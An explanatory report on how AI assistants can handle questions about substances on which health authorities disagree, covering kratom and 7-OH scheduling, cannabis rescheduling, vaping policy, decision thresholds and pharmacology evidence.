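# How AI assistants should advise when health authorities disagree about a substance

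## What health authorities decide and what people ask AI assistants

Kratom (*Mitragyna speciosa*) is a tree native to Southeast Asia. People chew its leaves, brew them as tea or swallow them as powder, often to self-treat pain, anxiety or opioid withdrawal. The main active compound, mitragynine, binds to the same brain receptors as codeine. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and most foods, about 1.7 million Americans used kratom in 2021. Suppose one of them asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, "Is kratom safe, and is it legal?"

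Kratom's legal status varies by place, so advice that is correct in Florida could get a reader in Connecticut arrested. Connecticut puts kratom in its strictest drug class and bans its sale, according to the Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026). PolitiFact reports that Florida has put only 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) in that class, not mitragynine. 7-OH is an opioid-like compound that occurs in trace amounts in the leaf and that manufacturers also sell in concentrated products. Malaysia, where the tree grows naturally, outlaws kratom, and the Ohio Board of Pharmacy counts 33 countries that do. The US federal government has just banned concentrated 7-OH but not the leaf, though the FDA warns people not to take kratom at all.

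### What each kind of body decides

A health authority is a public body that judges the safety or use of substances. There are many of them, and some appear to disagree because they answered different questions.

Medicines regulators, such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), judge whether a product works and is safe enough to sell as a treatment for a particular condition. (In the European Union, the EMA assesses the product and the European Commission signs the authorisation.) They normally act only when a company applies and supplies the trial data, so "not approved" can simply mean that no company has applied. This is the case for kratom in the United States. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy reports that no company has tried to develop a drug containing it, and the FDA says it will review the evidence if somebody applies.

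Food-safety agencies decide what companies may sell as food or as a supplement. In the United States the FDA also does this job, while in the EU the European Food Safety Authority gives the scientific opinion. The seller of a new ingredient usually has to show that it is safe, so an ingredient can fail the test before anyone has shown that it harms people. For kratom supplements, the FDA found "inadequate information to provide reasonable assurance" that the ingredient poses no significant or unreasonable risk. This finding is about missing proof of safety, and an assistant that reports it as "the FDA has found kratom to be dangerous" has changed its meaning. The FDA separately warns of liver damage, seizures and addiction, but those warnings rest on reports of harm and should be judged on that evidence.

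Drug-control agencies apply the criminal law. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Department of Justice, is primarily responsible for enforcing the Controlled Substances Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*. Health officials advise the DEA. In July 2025, for example, the FDA announced a recommendation to control certain 7-OH products, noting that the DEA has the final authority.

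Two bodies do comparable work internationally. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes an Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of outside scientists and clinicians who review what researchers know about a substance's harms, potential for dependence and medical uses. The committee can only make recommendations to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where the delegates of 53 governments vote on whether to add a substance to the drug treaties of 1961 and 1971, move it between schedules or remove it. Countries that have joined the treaties must apply at least the controls the treaties require. They may also set stricter ones, such as a ban on a plant that no treaty covers.

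Professional societies, such as associations of addiction doctors, matter here because they tell clinicians what to do for individual patients, which regulators mostly don't. They are not public bodies, and their guidelines have no direct legal force.

### Schedules, and three words that people mix up

Scheduling means placing a substance in a legal class that determines who may make, sell, prescribe or possess it. The United States has five classes. According to the FDA, a substance's class depends on its medical use, its potential for abuse, and its safety or likelihood of causing dependence. Schedule I, the strictest, is for substances that officials find to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

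The UN treaties use the same schedule numerals as US law, but with different meanings. Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty lists drugs for especially strict control, while US Schedule IV is a fairly mild class that includes common sedatives and sleeping pills. If an assistant calls something "a Schedule IV drug" without naming the system, readers can't tell how strictly it is controlled.

A schedule also need not cover everything sold under one name. In July 2026 the DEA (2026) gave notice that it would temporarily place 7-OH in Schedule I, but only above a threshold. The final order takes effect on 9 December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date...* (2026) sets out the order's two tests, which apply to 7-OH and to a semisynthetic relative, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl. A solid product is banned if it contains more than 1 milligram of the two compounds per gram, or if the mass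 of mitragynine divided by the mass of those compounds is less than 100. A powder with 15 milligrams of mitragynine and 0.3 milligrams of 7-OH per gram is well under the concentration limit, but it fails the second test because 15 divided by 0.3 is 50. Health officials say they chose the thresholds to exclude ordinary leaf, but the buyer of an unlabelled bag has no way to check whether its contents are exempt.

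Cannabis now has a similar split. A 2026 federal rule moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III, so even within US federal law, the schedule now depends on the product. In May, Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

People asking about legal status tend to run together "banned", "not approved" and "unregulated".

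A substance is banned where the law penalises selling or possessing it. Tennessee banned kratom in 2026, making possession a misdemeanour and distribution a felony, according to a briefing by the North Dakota Legislature. "Not approved" means that no medicines regulator has cleared a product as a treatment. This restricts what companies may sell and claim, but usually not whether a person may possess the product. "Unregulated" means that nobody has set specific rules for the product, such as an age limit, a purity standard or a maximum dose. General law on fraud and contaminated food still applies, but buyers have little assurance about what is in the packet. The FDA, for example, has found kratom products contaminated with *Salmonella* and with worrying levels of heavy metals.

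Kratom's legal status in the United States depends on the state and on whether someone is selling it or possessing it. The FDA says no one may lawfully market it anywhere in the country as a drug, a dietary supplement or an additive to ordinary food, but shops sell it anyway. In a state without a kratom law, a customer can buy a packet that, in the FDA's view, the shop had no right to sell as a supplement, and commit no federal drug offence by carrying it, provided the 7-OH content is low enough. California has passed no law aimed at kratom, PolitiFact reports, but officials there argue that selling food or drink containing it is already illegal because it is an unsafe additive. Elsewhere, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had some rules on possession, sale or manufacture as of January 2026. Neither "legal" nor "illegal" summarizes this well, so a user who has read two websites can easily come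 away confused.

### Three questions in one

Most people who ask "Is kratom safe, and is it legal?" want to know how risky it is, whether the law allows it where they are, and whether they should take it. These questions require different kinds of knowledge, and the answer to any one of them can change while the others stay the same. Tennessee's ban, for example, did not change how kratom affects the liver.

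Judging how risky a substance is requires evidence, and the size of the risk should be kept separate from the certainty of that evidence. The size of the risk is how many people come to harm, and how badly. Certainty is how likely further research is to change the estimate, and reviewers grade it from high to very low. A risk can be large and well established, as with smoking, or its size can be unknown because hardly anyone has studied it. The FDA concedes that there are few well-designed human studies of kratom. When certainty is low, the danger could be small or serious, so "there isn't much evidence of harm" is ambiguous, and a frightened user and a hopeful one will interpret it differently.

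An assistant also has to convey how sure it is. It is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes a hundred claims with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty should be true.

Whether the law allows a substance is closer to something an assistant can look up, but the assistant needs to know the place, the product and the date, and users often give none of these.

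No authority has answered whether a particular person should take kratom, because the answer depends on that person's circumstances. These include other medicines, pregnancy, liver disease, a history of addiction, what the person hopes to get from the drug and what they would take instead. Someone who uses kratom to stay off heroin faces a different choice from a student who is curious about it. Some people have already decided to take it or have already taken it, like Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who asked ChatGPT about adding the sedative Xanax to kratom hours before he died in May 2025. The useful help for them is harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from drug use without requiring the person to stop first.

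### How an assistant arrives at an answer

The assistants in question are large language models, and three things shape what they tell a user.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each error, and then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. The model's information about kratom comes from a mix of agency warnings, vendors' pages, journal articles and forum posts, and it does not store the FDA's view separately from Malaysia's. The training text also stops at some date, which was a serious limitation for this subject in 2026. The DEA published its first notices on 7-OH in early July, and on 26 August the DEA (2026) put three related compounds in Schedule I. New proposals followed in October and a final order in December. A model whose training text ended in June would have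 no information about these changes, but could still describe the old position fluently.

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and other companies have equivalents. Developers train models to follow such rules and can begin a conversation with further instructions that the user doesn't see. The rules cover matters such as when to refuse, how to handle contested claims and how much detail to give about drugs.

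The last factor is retrieval, in which the assistant searches a collection of documents and bases its answer on what it finds. In September 2026, for example, the DEA launched a chatbot, Ask REGIS, that answers from approved DEA documents. The agency warns that responses may be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and tells users to check them against the cited source. Retrieval can fix the problem of old training text, but the choice of documents largely determines whose view the user gets. A tool limited to DEA documents is a poor source on what the police in Connecticut will do.

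Searching the open web creates a different problem, because reputable pages conflict on basic facts. The North Dakota briefing lists Kansas among the states that put kratom in Schedule I, but PolitiFact's list of states with bans omits it. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy names Rhode Island, which is on neither of the other lists. The North Dakota briefing, apparently written before the final order, also gives the federal threshold for 7-OH as 0.05 per cent, but the threshold of 1 milligram per gram is 0.1 per cent. An assistant that retrieves only one of these pages may give a Kansas resident a wrong but cited answer about whether kratom is illegal there.

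### How many people ask

The best independent figures come from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. In a survey of 2,480 US adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29 per cent use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. In an earlier poll by KFF (2026), from February and March, 32 per cent said they had turned to a chatbot for advice on physical or mental health in the past year. Far more had turned to doctors and other professionals (80 per cent) or search engines (68 per cent), although many search engines now put an AI summary at the top of the page.

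The companies' own numbers are larger. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported in January, from OpenAI's data, that more than 40 million people a day worldwide were using ChatGPT for health information and that over 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages concerned health care. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the rollout of a feature that lets American users connect their medical records. By then, OpenAI was reporting that more than 300 million people a week asked health questions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). Only OpenAI holds the records behind these counts, and "health" broadly includes insurance plans and hospital bills.

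OpenAI's survey is harder to reconcile with KFF's. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that three in five US adults had used AI for health in the past three months. That is nearly twice the share KFF found over a full year. The two surveys can't have been measuring the same thing, and since KFF publishes its sampling and its questions, "about three in ten American adults" seems the safer figure.

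None of these sources counts questions about kratom, cannabis or any other drug that health authorities disagree about, but KFF's data on motives suggest why people might ask a chatbot such questions. Among people who had used AI for health, 36 per cent said a major reason was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. Among users under 30, 38 per cent said a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58 per cent later saw a doctor or other provider about it.

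## Why authorities reach different conclusions about the same substance

Since 2016, the UN has stopped grouping cannabis with heroin, and US health officials have gone from seeing no accepted medical use for it to accepting three. Someone who asks a chatbot about cannabis may already have read any of these positions, old or new.

Authorities disagree about a substance for five main reasons. They may have reviewed different evidence, often years apart, or applied different legal tests. They may require different probabilities of harm before they restrict something, or compare the substance with different alternatives. Politicians or companies may also have pressured them. The dispute over cannabis involves all five, though nicotine is a clearer example of authorities comparing a substance with different alternatives.

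### An old listing and a new review

When governments adopted the 1961 UN drug treaty, scientists had not yet identified delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) as the main compound that makes cannabis users high. The treaty therefore lists the plant and its resin, while the 1971 treaty lists THC. In recommendations the WHO issued in January 2019, its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence pointed out that this is odd, since cocaine is in the same schedule as coca leaf and morphine is in the same schedule as opium. The split reflects what chemists knew at the time, not a finding that THC and cannabis carry different risks.

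The committee also objected to the listing of cannabis in Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which is for drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and harm and have little or no therapeutic use. The committee wrote that heroin and the several fentanyl-like opioids on that list carry a significant risk of death and that cannabis does not. It conceded that robust evidence for medical use was limited, but some cannabis preparations helped with certain forms of pain and epilepsy. It recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV.

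The committee also recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I of the same treaty because of the high rates of public health problems from cannabis and their global extent, although it did not think cannabis was as risky as most other drugs in that schedule. A moderately harmful drug with a very large number of users can do more total damage than a deadlier drug with few users. Total damage is a sensible concern for a treaty, but a person can learn little from it about their own risk.

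### One report, opposite votes

Governments that largely agreed about the harms of cannabis voted on opposite sides in December 2020, when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided whether to remove it from Schedule IV. UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* gives the result as 27 in favour of removal, 25 against and one abstention. All the governments had the same WHO recommendations. Chile voted against removal, citing links with depression, anxiety, cognitive deficits and psychotic symptoms. Japan said that non-medical use "might give rise to negative health and social impacts, especially among youth". The WHO committee had listed most of these harms itself. The United States voted for removal but said that cannabis still posed significant risks to public health.

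The commission rejected the other five recommendations, according to MJBizDaily's *United Nations approves WHO recommendation to reschedule cannabis in historic vote*, and a vote against one of them did not always mean disagreement with the science. One recommendation would have spelled out that the treaties do not control preparations of cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, if they contain no more than 0.2 per cent THC. Some governments opposed it because they thought the treaties didn't cover CBD in the first place. (UN News gives the limit as 2 per cent, ten times the committee's figure, so an assistant that retrieved only that page would repeat the mistake.)

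A little arithmetic shows how two bodies can agree about the evidence and still decide differently. Suppose a body is deciding whether to restrict a substance. Let *p* be the probability that the substance does serious harm, *H* the harm that a restriction avoids if the fear is right, and *B* the benefit that people lose if the fear is wrong. Restricting is the better bet when the expected harm avoided is larger than the expected benefit lost:

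*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and therefore

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the body's decision threshold, the probability of serious harm above which it restricts the substance. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*.

Suppose two bodies both put *p* at 0.2. One thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a needless ban, so *H* = 9 and *B* = 1. Its threshold is 0.10, so it restricts the substance. The other thinks missing the danger would be only twice as bad, so *H* = 2 and *B* = 1. Its threshold is about 0.33, so it doesn't restrict the substance, though neither body has misread a study. New research that moved *p* from 0.2 to 0.3 would change neither decision, but evidence that moved it below 0.10 or above 0.33 would bring them into agreement.

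*H* also depends on how well a ban works. If the first body learned that a ban would prevent only a third as much harm as it had expected, *H* would fall from 9 to 3, its threshold would rise to 0.25, and it would no longer restrict. The German government made a similar argument for the law that took effect in April 2024, which lets adults possess and grow limited amounts of cannabis. Its health ministry warned young people about damage to the developing brain, but argued that use had been rising despite the ban and that illegal sellers supplied contaminated products to anyone who paid. The German Medical Association opposed the law, largely because it expected more harm to young people. The two sides disagreed partly about what legalisation does, which researchers can study, and partly about how much harm to young people would be too much.

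The formula treats restriction as all or nothing, but a government can also set an age limit or cap the THC content. Authorities rarely publish anything like *H* and *B*, and anyone who picks the values after seeing a decision can make that decision look rational. A difference in thresholds would explain the 2020 vote well, but some delegations may simply have voted with their allies.

### Whether scientists can leave the threshold to others

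The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments in their own work, although the formula suggests that they only estimate *p* and officials decide what follows. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. On this view, a toxicologist who writes "safe at this dose" has already weighed *H* against *B*. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

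Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act set the threshold for acting on it. Jeffrey noted that people use the same hypothesis for many different decisions, so no single standard of acceptance suits them all. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough to give to animals but not to children. An AI assistant is in much the same position when a cancer patient with nausea and a teenager whose brother has schizophrenia ask about the same substance, because no single threshold would suit both.

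Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas's objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is harder to answer, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Douglas looked at studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at different times and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. The estimated risk is higher if a pathologist counts borderline slides as cancer than if they count them as benign.

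Cannabis researchers face similar choices, such as whether to group brief psychosis-like experiences with schizophrenia. Jeffrey's division still seems the right aim for an assistant, provided the assistant also says what the researchers counted as harm.

### Two tests for one legal phrase

To move a drug out of US Schedule I, the DEA has to find that the drug has a "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". The Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) explains that two federal agencies have read this phrase very differently.

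From 1992 the DEA recognised a medical use only if the drug had FDA approval or passed a five-part test. The test required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies proving that the drug works, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. These requirements closely follow what a company must show to get a medicine approved. The DEA applied the test to successive petitions and found each time that cannabis failed.

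In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, used a two-part test instead. It asked whether licensed clinicians had widespread experience with the drug under state medical programmes, and whether at least one of those uses had "some credible scientific support". Medical cannabis was legal in 38 states, so the first part was easy to satisfy. For the second, the FDA examined seven conditions. HHS's *Basis for the Recommendation to Reschedule Marijuana into Schedule III* (2023) accepts three uses: loss of appetite due to a medical condition, nausea and vomiting, and pain. It does not accept the other four, which were anxiety, epilepsy, inflammatory bowel disease and post-traumatic stress disorder. HHS stressed that it was not claiming the proof of safety and effectiveness that FDA approval would require. It is therefore correct both that US health officials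 accept that cannabis has medical uses and that the FDA has not approved the cannabis plant for any use.

In April 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow" and that passing the HHS test was enough. They were deciding what a statute meant, which clinical trials could not have settled.

New evidence only partly explains why HHS changed its advice on cannabis, because HHS also changed its test for medical use. When the DEA (2016) last refused to reschedule cannabis, HHS had advised keeping it in US Schedule I. Seven years later, HHS recommended Schedule III. The old test required proof that the drug works, and HHS's 2023 evidence would probably have failed it. HHS also had newer data on harm, which compared cannabis with drugs including heroin, cocaine, sedatives and alcohol. Cannabis ranked at or near the bottom for overdose deaths and,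 after adjustment for the number of users, for emergency visits. But these rankings don't settle the schedule, since HHS admitted that they often fail to match where the law places the comparison drugs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had aligned with HHS in all 84 scheduling cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026) in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. The 2016 refusal therefore also doesn't fit the popular story of a police agency overruling doctors.

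### Presidents, ministers and timing

Political pressure is hard to prove, because officials rarely record it and suspicious timing can have innocent explanations. American presidents have been unusually open about their involvement in cannabis policy, though. President Biden asked for the HHS review in 2022. President Trump signed an executive order on medical cannabis research in December 2025, and in April 2026 complained that officials were "slow-walking" rescheduling (FDA Law Blog, 2026). Shortly afterwards, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, withdrew a stalled 2024 proposal covering all cannabis and issued a narrower order.

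That order, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), moved FDA-approved cannabis products and cannabis under a state medical licence to US Schedule III, and left everything else that federal law defines as marijuana in Schedule I. The same flower can therefore be in Schedule III at a medical dispensary and Schedule I at a recreational shop. Blanche relied on a power to carry out treaty obligations, which he read as letting him skip the usual medical findings, although he wrote that he had picked the option closest to what HHS found. Trump's complaint may well explain the order's timing, but not the scientific case, which HHS had made under the previous president.

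The scheduling of the remaining cannabis is still in dispute. The Justice Department scheduled a hearing, starting on 29 June 2026, on moving all cannabis to US Schedule III. In late September the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case after opponents asked him to consider the GAO's report, which had found gaps in the scheduling process. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed further briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis. In their final briefs, the DEA defended the proposal and its opponents argued that procedural failings were fatal to it, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). As of 6 November the judge had not made his recommendation, which will not bind the DEA. The campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana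 and the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association are also challenging the April order in court, where they filed a petition for review on 4 May.

In 2022 Thailand took the cannabis plant off its list of narcotics, a policy that the health minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, and his party had campaigned on, and thousands of shops opened. In June 2025 the party left the governing coalition, and within days a health minister from a rival party restricted sales of cannabis flower to people with a prescription. Officials cited use by young people and smuggling, which were real problems but had existed before the coalition changed. The reversal does not show that scientists had discovered something new about cannabis.

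### What the evidence on cannabis can settle

The most serious harm in dispute is psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices. The risk depends heavily on how much cannabis people use. *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health* describes a study in Europe and Brazil in which the risk of psychosis was five times as high in daily users of high-potency cannabis as in non-users, and twice as high in daily users of low-potency cannabis. The researchers found no association with psychotic disorders in people who used cannabis less than once a week. However, even a first high dose of THC can bring on a short-lived psychotic episode.

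One objection is that people with an inherited tendency to schizophrenia may be more likely to use cannabis. *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* tests this by adding to the analysis a score that combines many genetic variants linked to the illness. It reports odds ratios, which are the odds of a psychotic disorder in users divided by the odds in non-users. For daily use the ratio was 3.7 both with and without the genetic score (95 per cent confidence interval 2.59 to 5.35 with it). For weekly use it fell only slightly when the score was added, from 2.42 to 2.31. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because these scores capture only part of inherited risk. The fivefold figure and these ratios come from the same European research project, so they don't independently confirm each other, though the genetic analysis found a similar pattern in a separate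 British sample.

*Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* pools ten studies and finds an odds ratio of 2.88 (2.24 to 3.70). It counts psychosis-like events together with schizophrenia, the kind of choice Douglas had in mind, so the figure is not an estimate for schizophrenia alone. The paper concludes that cannabis probably contributes to the illness, especially when people use it in adolescence. Bramness (2026) writes in *Cannabis and psychosis* that some debate persists about whether cannabis can cause lasting psychosis.

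If someone's lifetime chance of a psychotic disorder were 1 per cent without cannabis, an odds ratio of 3.7 would mean a chance of about 3.6 per cent with it, assuming the whole association is causal. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* cites a much higher figure, from a meta-analysis in which 34 per cent of people with cannabis-induced psychosis went on to develop schizophrenia, against 10 per cent of those with alcohol-induced psychosis. But everyone in that group had already had a psychotic episode, and some may have been in the early stages of schizophrenia anyway, so an assistant should not quote the 34 per cent figure to an ordinary user as their risk.

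HHS cites a survey in which 9 per cent of people who had ever used cannabis became dependent on it at some point, compared with 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 per cent for opiates and 15 per cent for alcohol. The survey dates from the early 1990s, when cannabis was much weaker. HHS puts the rate of cannabis use disorder, the current diagnosis, at 10 to 20 per cent among regular users. Withdrawal is common in frequent users (47 per cent in one large meta-analysis) but usually milder than alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal.

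The evidence that cannabis relieves chronic pain is fairly good, but the average benefit is small. *Medical cannabis or cannabinoids for chronic non-cancer and cancer related pain* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) pooled randomised trials of products that patients mostly swallowed or sprayed into the mouth. Compared with placebo, these products reduced pain by an extra half a centimetre on a 10-centimetre scale, and about 10 more patients in every 100 improved noticeably. In a trial published in 2025, Karst and colleagues tested a cannabis extract in 820 people with chronic low back pain. The extract reduced pain by 0.6 points more than placebo on a scale of 0 to 10. The manufacturer paid for that trial, but the result is close to the earlier estimate. HHS could reasonably call this kind of evidence credible support, while England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges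 whether treatments are worth offering, advises against THC medicines for chronic pain.

Better genetic studies and long follow-ups could show how much of the association between cannabis and psychosis is causal. A new survey could update the dependence figures for today's stronger products, and larger trials could identify which patients get more than half a point of relief. With those results, the DEA would still have to decide what "accepted medical use" means, and a parliament would still have to decide how many cases of psychosis outweigh the freedom of adults who use cannabis without trouble.

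### Nicotine and the choice of comparison

Whether vaping is safe depends on what it replaces. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, said in 2015 that vaping was around 95 per cent less harmful than smoking. The figure came largely from an expert panel's judgement, and *The Lancet* criticised it as poorly supported. A government-commissioned review in 2022 did not give so exact a figure, but still concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term. The National Health Service encourages smokers to switch to vaping and tells non-smokers not to start.

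Australia has given more weight to the risk of vaping among young people who would otherwise not use nicotine. Since July 2024, only pharmacies there may sell vapes. The European Union lets ordinary shops sell them but caps the nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre. In December 2023, the WHO called for urgent action to protect children and said that vapes sold as consumer products had not been shown to help people quit smoking at the population level.

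A simple calculation shows how much the comparison matters. Set the harm of smoking at 100, the harm of vaping at *v* and the harm of using neither at zero. Let *s* be the share of vapers who would otherwise smoke. Vaping saves each of them 100 − *v* and costs each of the others *v*, so it reduces total harm when

*s*(100 − *v*) > (1 − *s*)*v*

which simplifies to *s* > *v*/100. If vaping does 5 per cent of the harm of smoking, it reduces total harm as long as more than 5 per cent of vapers would otherwise smoke. If it does 40 per cent of the harm, more than 40 per cent of them must be people who would otherwise smoke. Most British adults who vape are smokers or former smokers, whereas many teenagers who vape have never smoked. Officials who have adults in mind and officials who have teenagers in mind can therefore look at the same product and reach opposite conclusions. The calculation leaves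 out people who start with vaping and move on to cigarettes, and how many do so is itself in dispute.

Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone compares vaping with smoking. The Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, found with high certainty that about 1.6 times as many people quit smoking with nicotine vapes as with patches or gum. That finding comes from trials in which researchers gave vapes to people who wanted to quit. The WHO was describing what happens when shops sell vapes to everyone. Both findings can be right, and better population studies could reduce the disagreement.

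The EU has banned the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that people tuck under the lip, since 1992, though Sweden got an exemption when it joined. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 2018, citing among other things the risk that snus would attract young people. In 2019 the FDA allowed the manufacturer Swedish Match to advertise that using its General brand "instead of cigarettes" lowers the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and several other illnesses. The evidence supports that comparison well, but an assistant that leaves out "instead of cigarettes" would be making a false claim.

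### Identifying the disagreement before describing it

Before an assistant tells a user that authorities disagree, it should work out what they disagree about. It can often do this from the authorities' own documents.

Review dates are the easiest thing to check. If one body last reviewed the substance in 2015 and another in 2023, the assistant should find out what evidence appeared in between. It should then look at what each body had to decide, since an agency that refuses to approve a medicine and one that refuses to ban a plant may not disagree. It should also check what each body compared the substance with, which is often easy to miss in a phrase such as "less harmful than".

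When two bodies disagree despite answering the same question with similar evidence and the same comparison, they probably used different thresholds. The assistant should present this as an inference unless the bodies have said how they weighed the two kinds of mistake. It should mention political or commercial pressure only when something is on the record, such as a president's public complaint or a company's funding of a trial. Even then, it should report the evidence, because officials under pressure sometimes make the right decision.

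Suppose a user writes, "The WHO says cannabis has medical uses, but the US government says it has none. Who's right?" An assistant that replies "experts disagree" creates false balance by presenting two positions as equally supported when they aren't. The user's account of the US position is also out of date. The assistant would do better to say that US health officials have accepted three medical uses since 2023, under a looser test than the DEA had used. It should also say that the FDA still hasn't approved the plant itself as a medicine, and that the average benefit for chronic pain is small.

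A parent who asks about a 17-year-old smoking high-potency cannabis every day needs a different answer. The assistant should open with the fivefold association with psychosis, because officials' disagreement about whether to ban cannabis has little bearing on the parent's question.

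## Kratom: the evidence and the official positions

Researchers have tested cannabis medicines in dozens of randomised trials and followed cannabis users for decades, but for kratom they have only a handful of small dosing studies. The products sold as kratom have also changed since those studies began. Until a few years ago, American shops usually sold ground leaf or a leaf extract. They may now also sell flavoured tablets of concentrated 7-OH, often labelled "kratom". Evidence about one of these kinds of product is of little use in judging the other.

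### How mitragynine and 7-OH work

Opioids relieve pain, and slow breathing, mainly by activating mu-opioid receptors on nerve cells. Two numbers describe how strongly a drug does this. *E*max is the largest effect it can produce at any dose, and EC50 is the concentration at which it produces half of that. In the simplest model, a drug at concentration *C* has

effect = *E*max × *C* / (*C* + EC50)

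In *Synthetic and Receptor Signaling Explorations of the Mitragyna Alkaloids* (2016), Kruegel and colleagues measured the maximum effect and potency of mitragynine and 7-OH on human receptors in cultured cells. Compared with a standard opioid that activates the receptor fully, mitragynine reached a maximum of about 34 per cent and 7-OH about 47 per cent. Both are therefore partial agonists, drugs that produce only part of the full effect even when they occupy every receptor. They differed far more in potency. The EC50, the concentration that produces half a drug's maximum effect, was about 339 nanomolar for mitragynine and 35 for 7-OH, so 7-OH needed only about a tenth of the concentration. From these values, the calculated effect at 340 nanomolar is about 17 per cent for mitragynine and 43 per cent for 7-OH.

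Tissue that has more receptors than it needs can respond fully to a partial agonist, and in animals 7-OH relieves pain at lower doses than morphine does. A drug is therefore not safe just because it is a partial agonist, though sellers sometimes use the term as if it meant "safe".

A liver enzyme, CYP3A, also converts some of the mitragynine a person swallows into 7-OH. In a second study, in 2019, Kruegel and colleagues found that mice given mitragynine had enough 7-OH in their brains to explain most of the pain relief. Someone who drinks kratom tea is therefore exposed to 7-OH too, but the enzyme limits how fast it forms.

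That limit may matter for breathing. Hill and colleagues reported in 2022 that beyond a certain dose, more mitragynine did little to slow breathing further in mice, but they found no such ceiling with 7-OH. They concluded that the enzyme can convert only so much mitragynine at a time, and swallowing ready-made 7-OH bypasses this step. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the US National Institute on Drug Abuse says that researchers have not found that leaf or mitragynine causes the slow, shallow breathing of a life-threatening opioid overdose. They have found that 7-OH does, and that naloxone, the standard antidote to opioids, reverses it. Because mitragynine did slow breathing in mice, the lack of such a finding for leaf or mitragynine doesn't show that they can't cause this effect.

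Three grams of leaf powder with 1.5 per cent mitragynine and 0.01 per cent 7-OH contain 45 milligrams of mitragynine and 0.3 milligrams of 7-OH. A single tablet with 15 milligrams of 7-OH contains 50 times as much 7-OH as that serving of leaf. The liver also converts some of the mitragynine into 7-OH, so the true difference in exposure is smaller than fiftyfold, but nobody has measured it well in people. In 2019, Hemby and colleagues found that rats would press a lever for infusions of 7-OH, a standard sign that a drug could be addictive, but not for mitragynine.

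Manufacturers have since introduced more potent compounds. Mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), which chemists make by rearranging 7-OH, first appeared in consumer products in 2024, and a derivative called MGM-15 followed in September 2025. The DEA puts MGPI at about 100 times the potency of mitragynine at the mu-opioid receptor, and MGM-15 at about 50 times the potency of morphine in animals. These figures compare potency per milligram, so they don't mean that an MGM-15 tablet is 50 times as dangerous as a morphine pill, but manufacturers have much less room for error when measuring the dose.

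### Dosing studies and surveys

In controlled studies, researchers know what people took, which is rarely true of other evidence about kratom. In the FDA's pilot study, 40 volunteers took capsules of leaf powder or placebo, in single doses of up to 12 grams. Researchers recorded no serious adverse events, and the main complaint was nausea at the higher doses. Huestis and colleagues (2024) gave healthy adults up to 4 grams of leaf a day for 15 days, also without serious harm. Mitragynine left the blood slowly, with a half-life of nearly two days after a single dose, so it builds up in people who take kratom daily.

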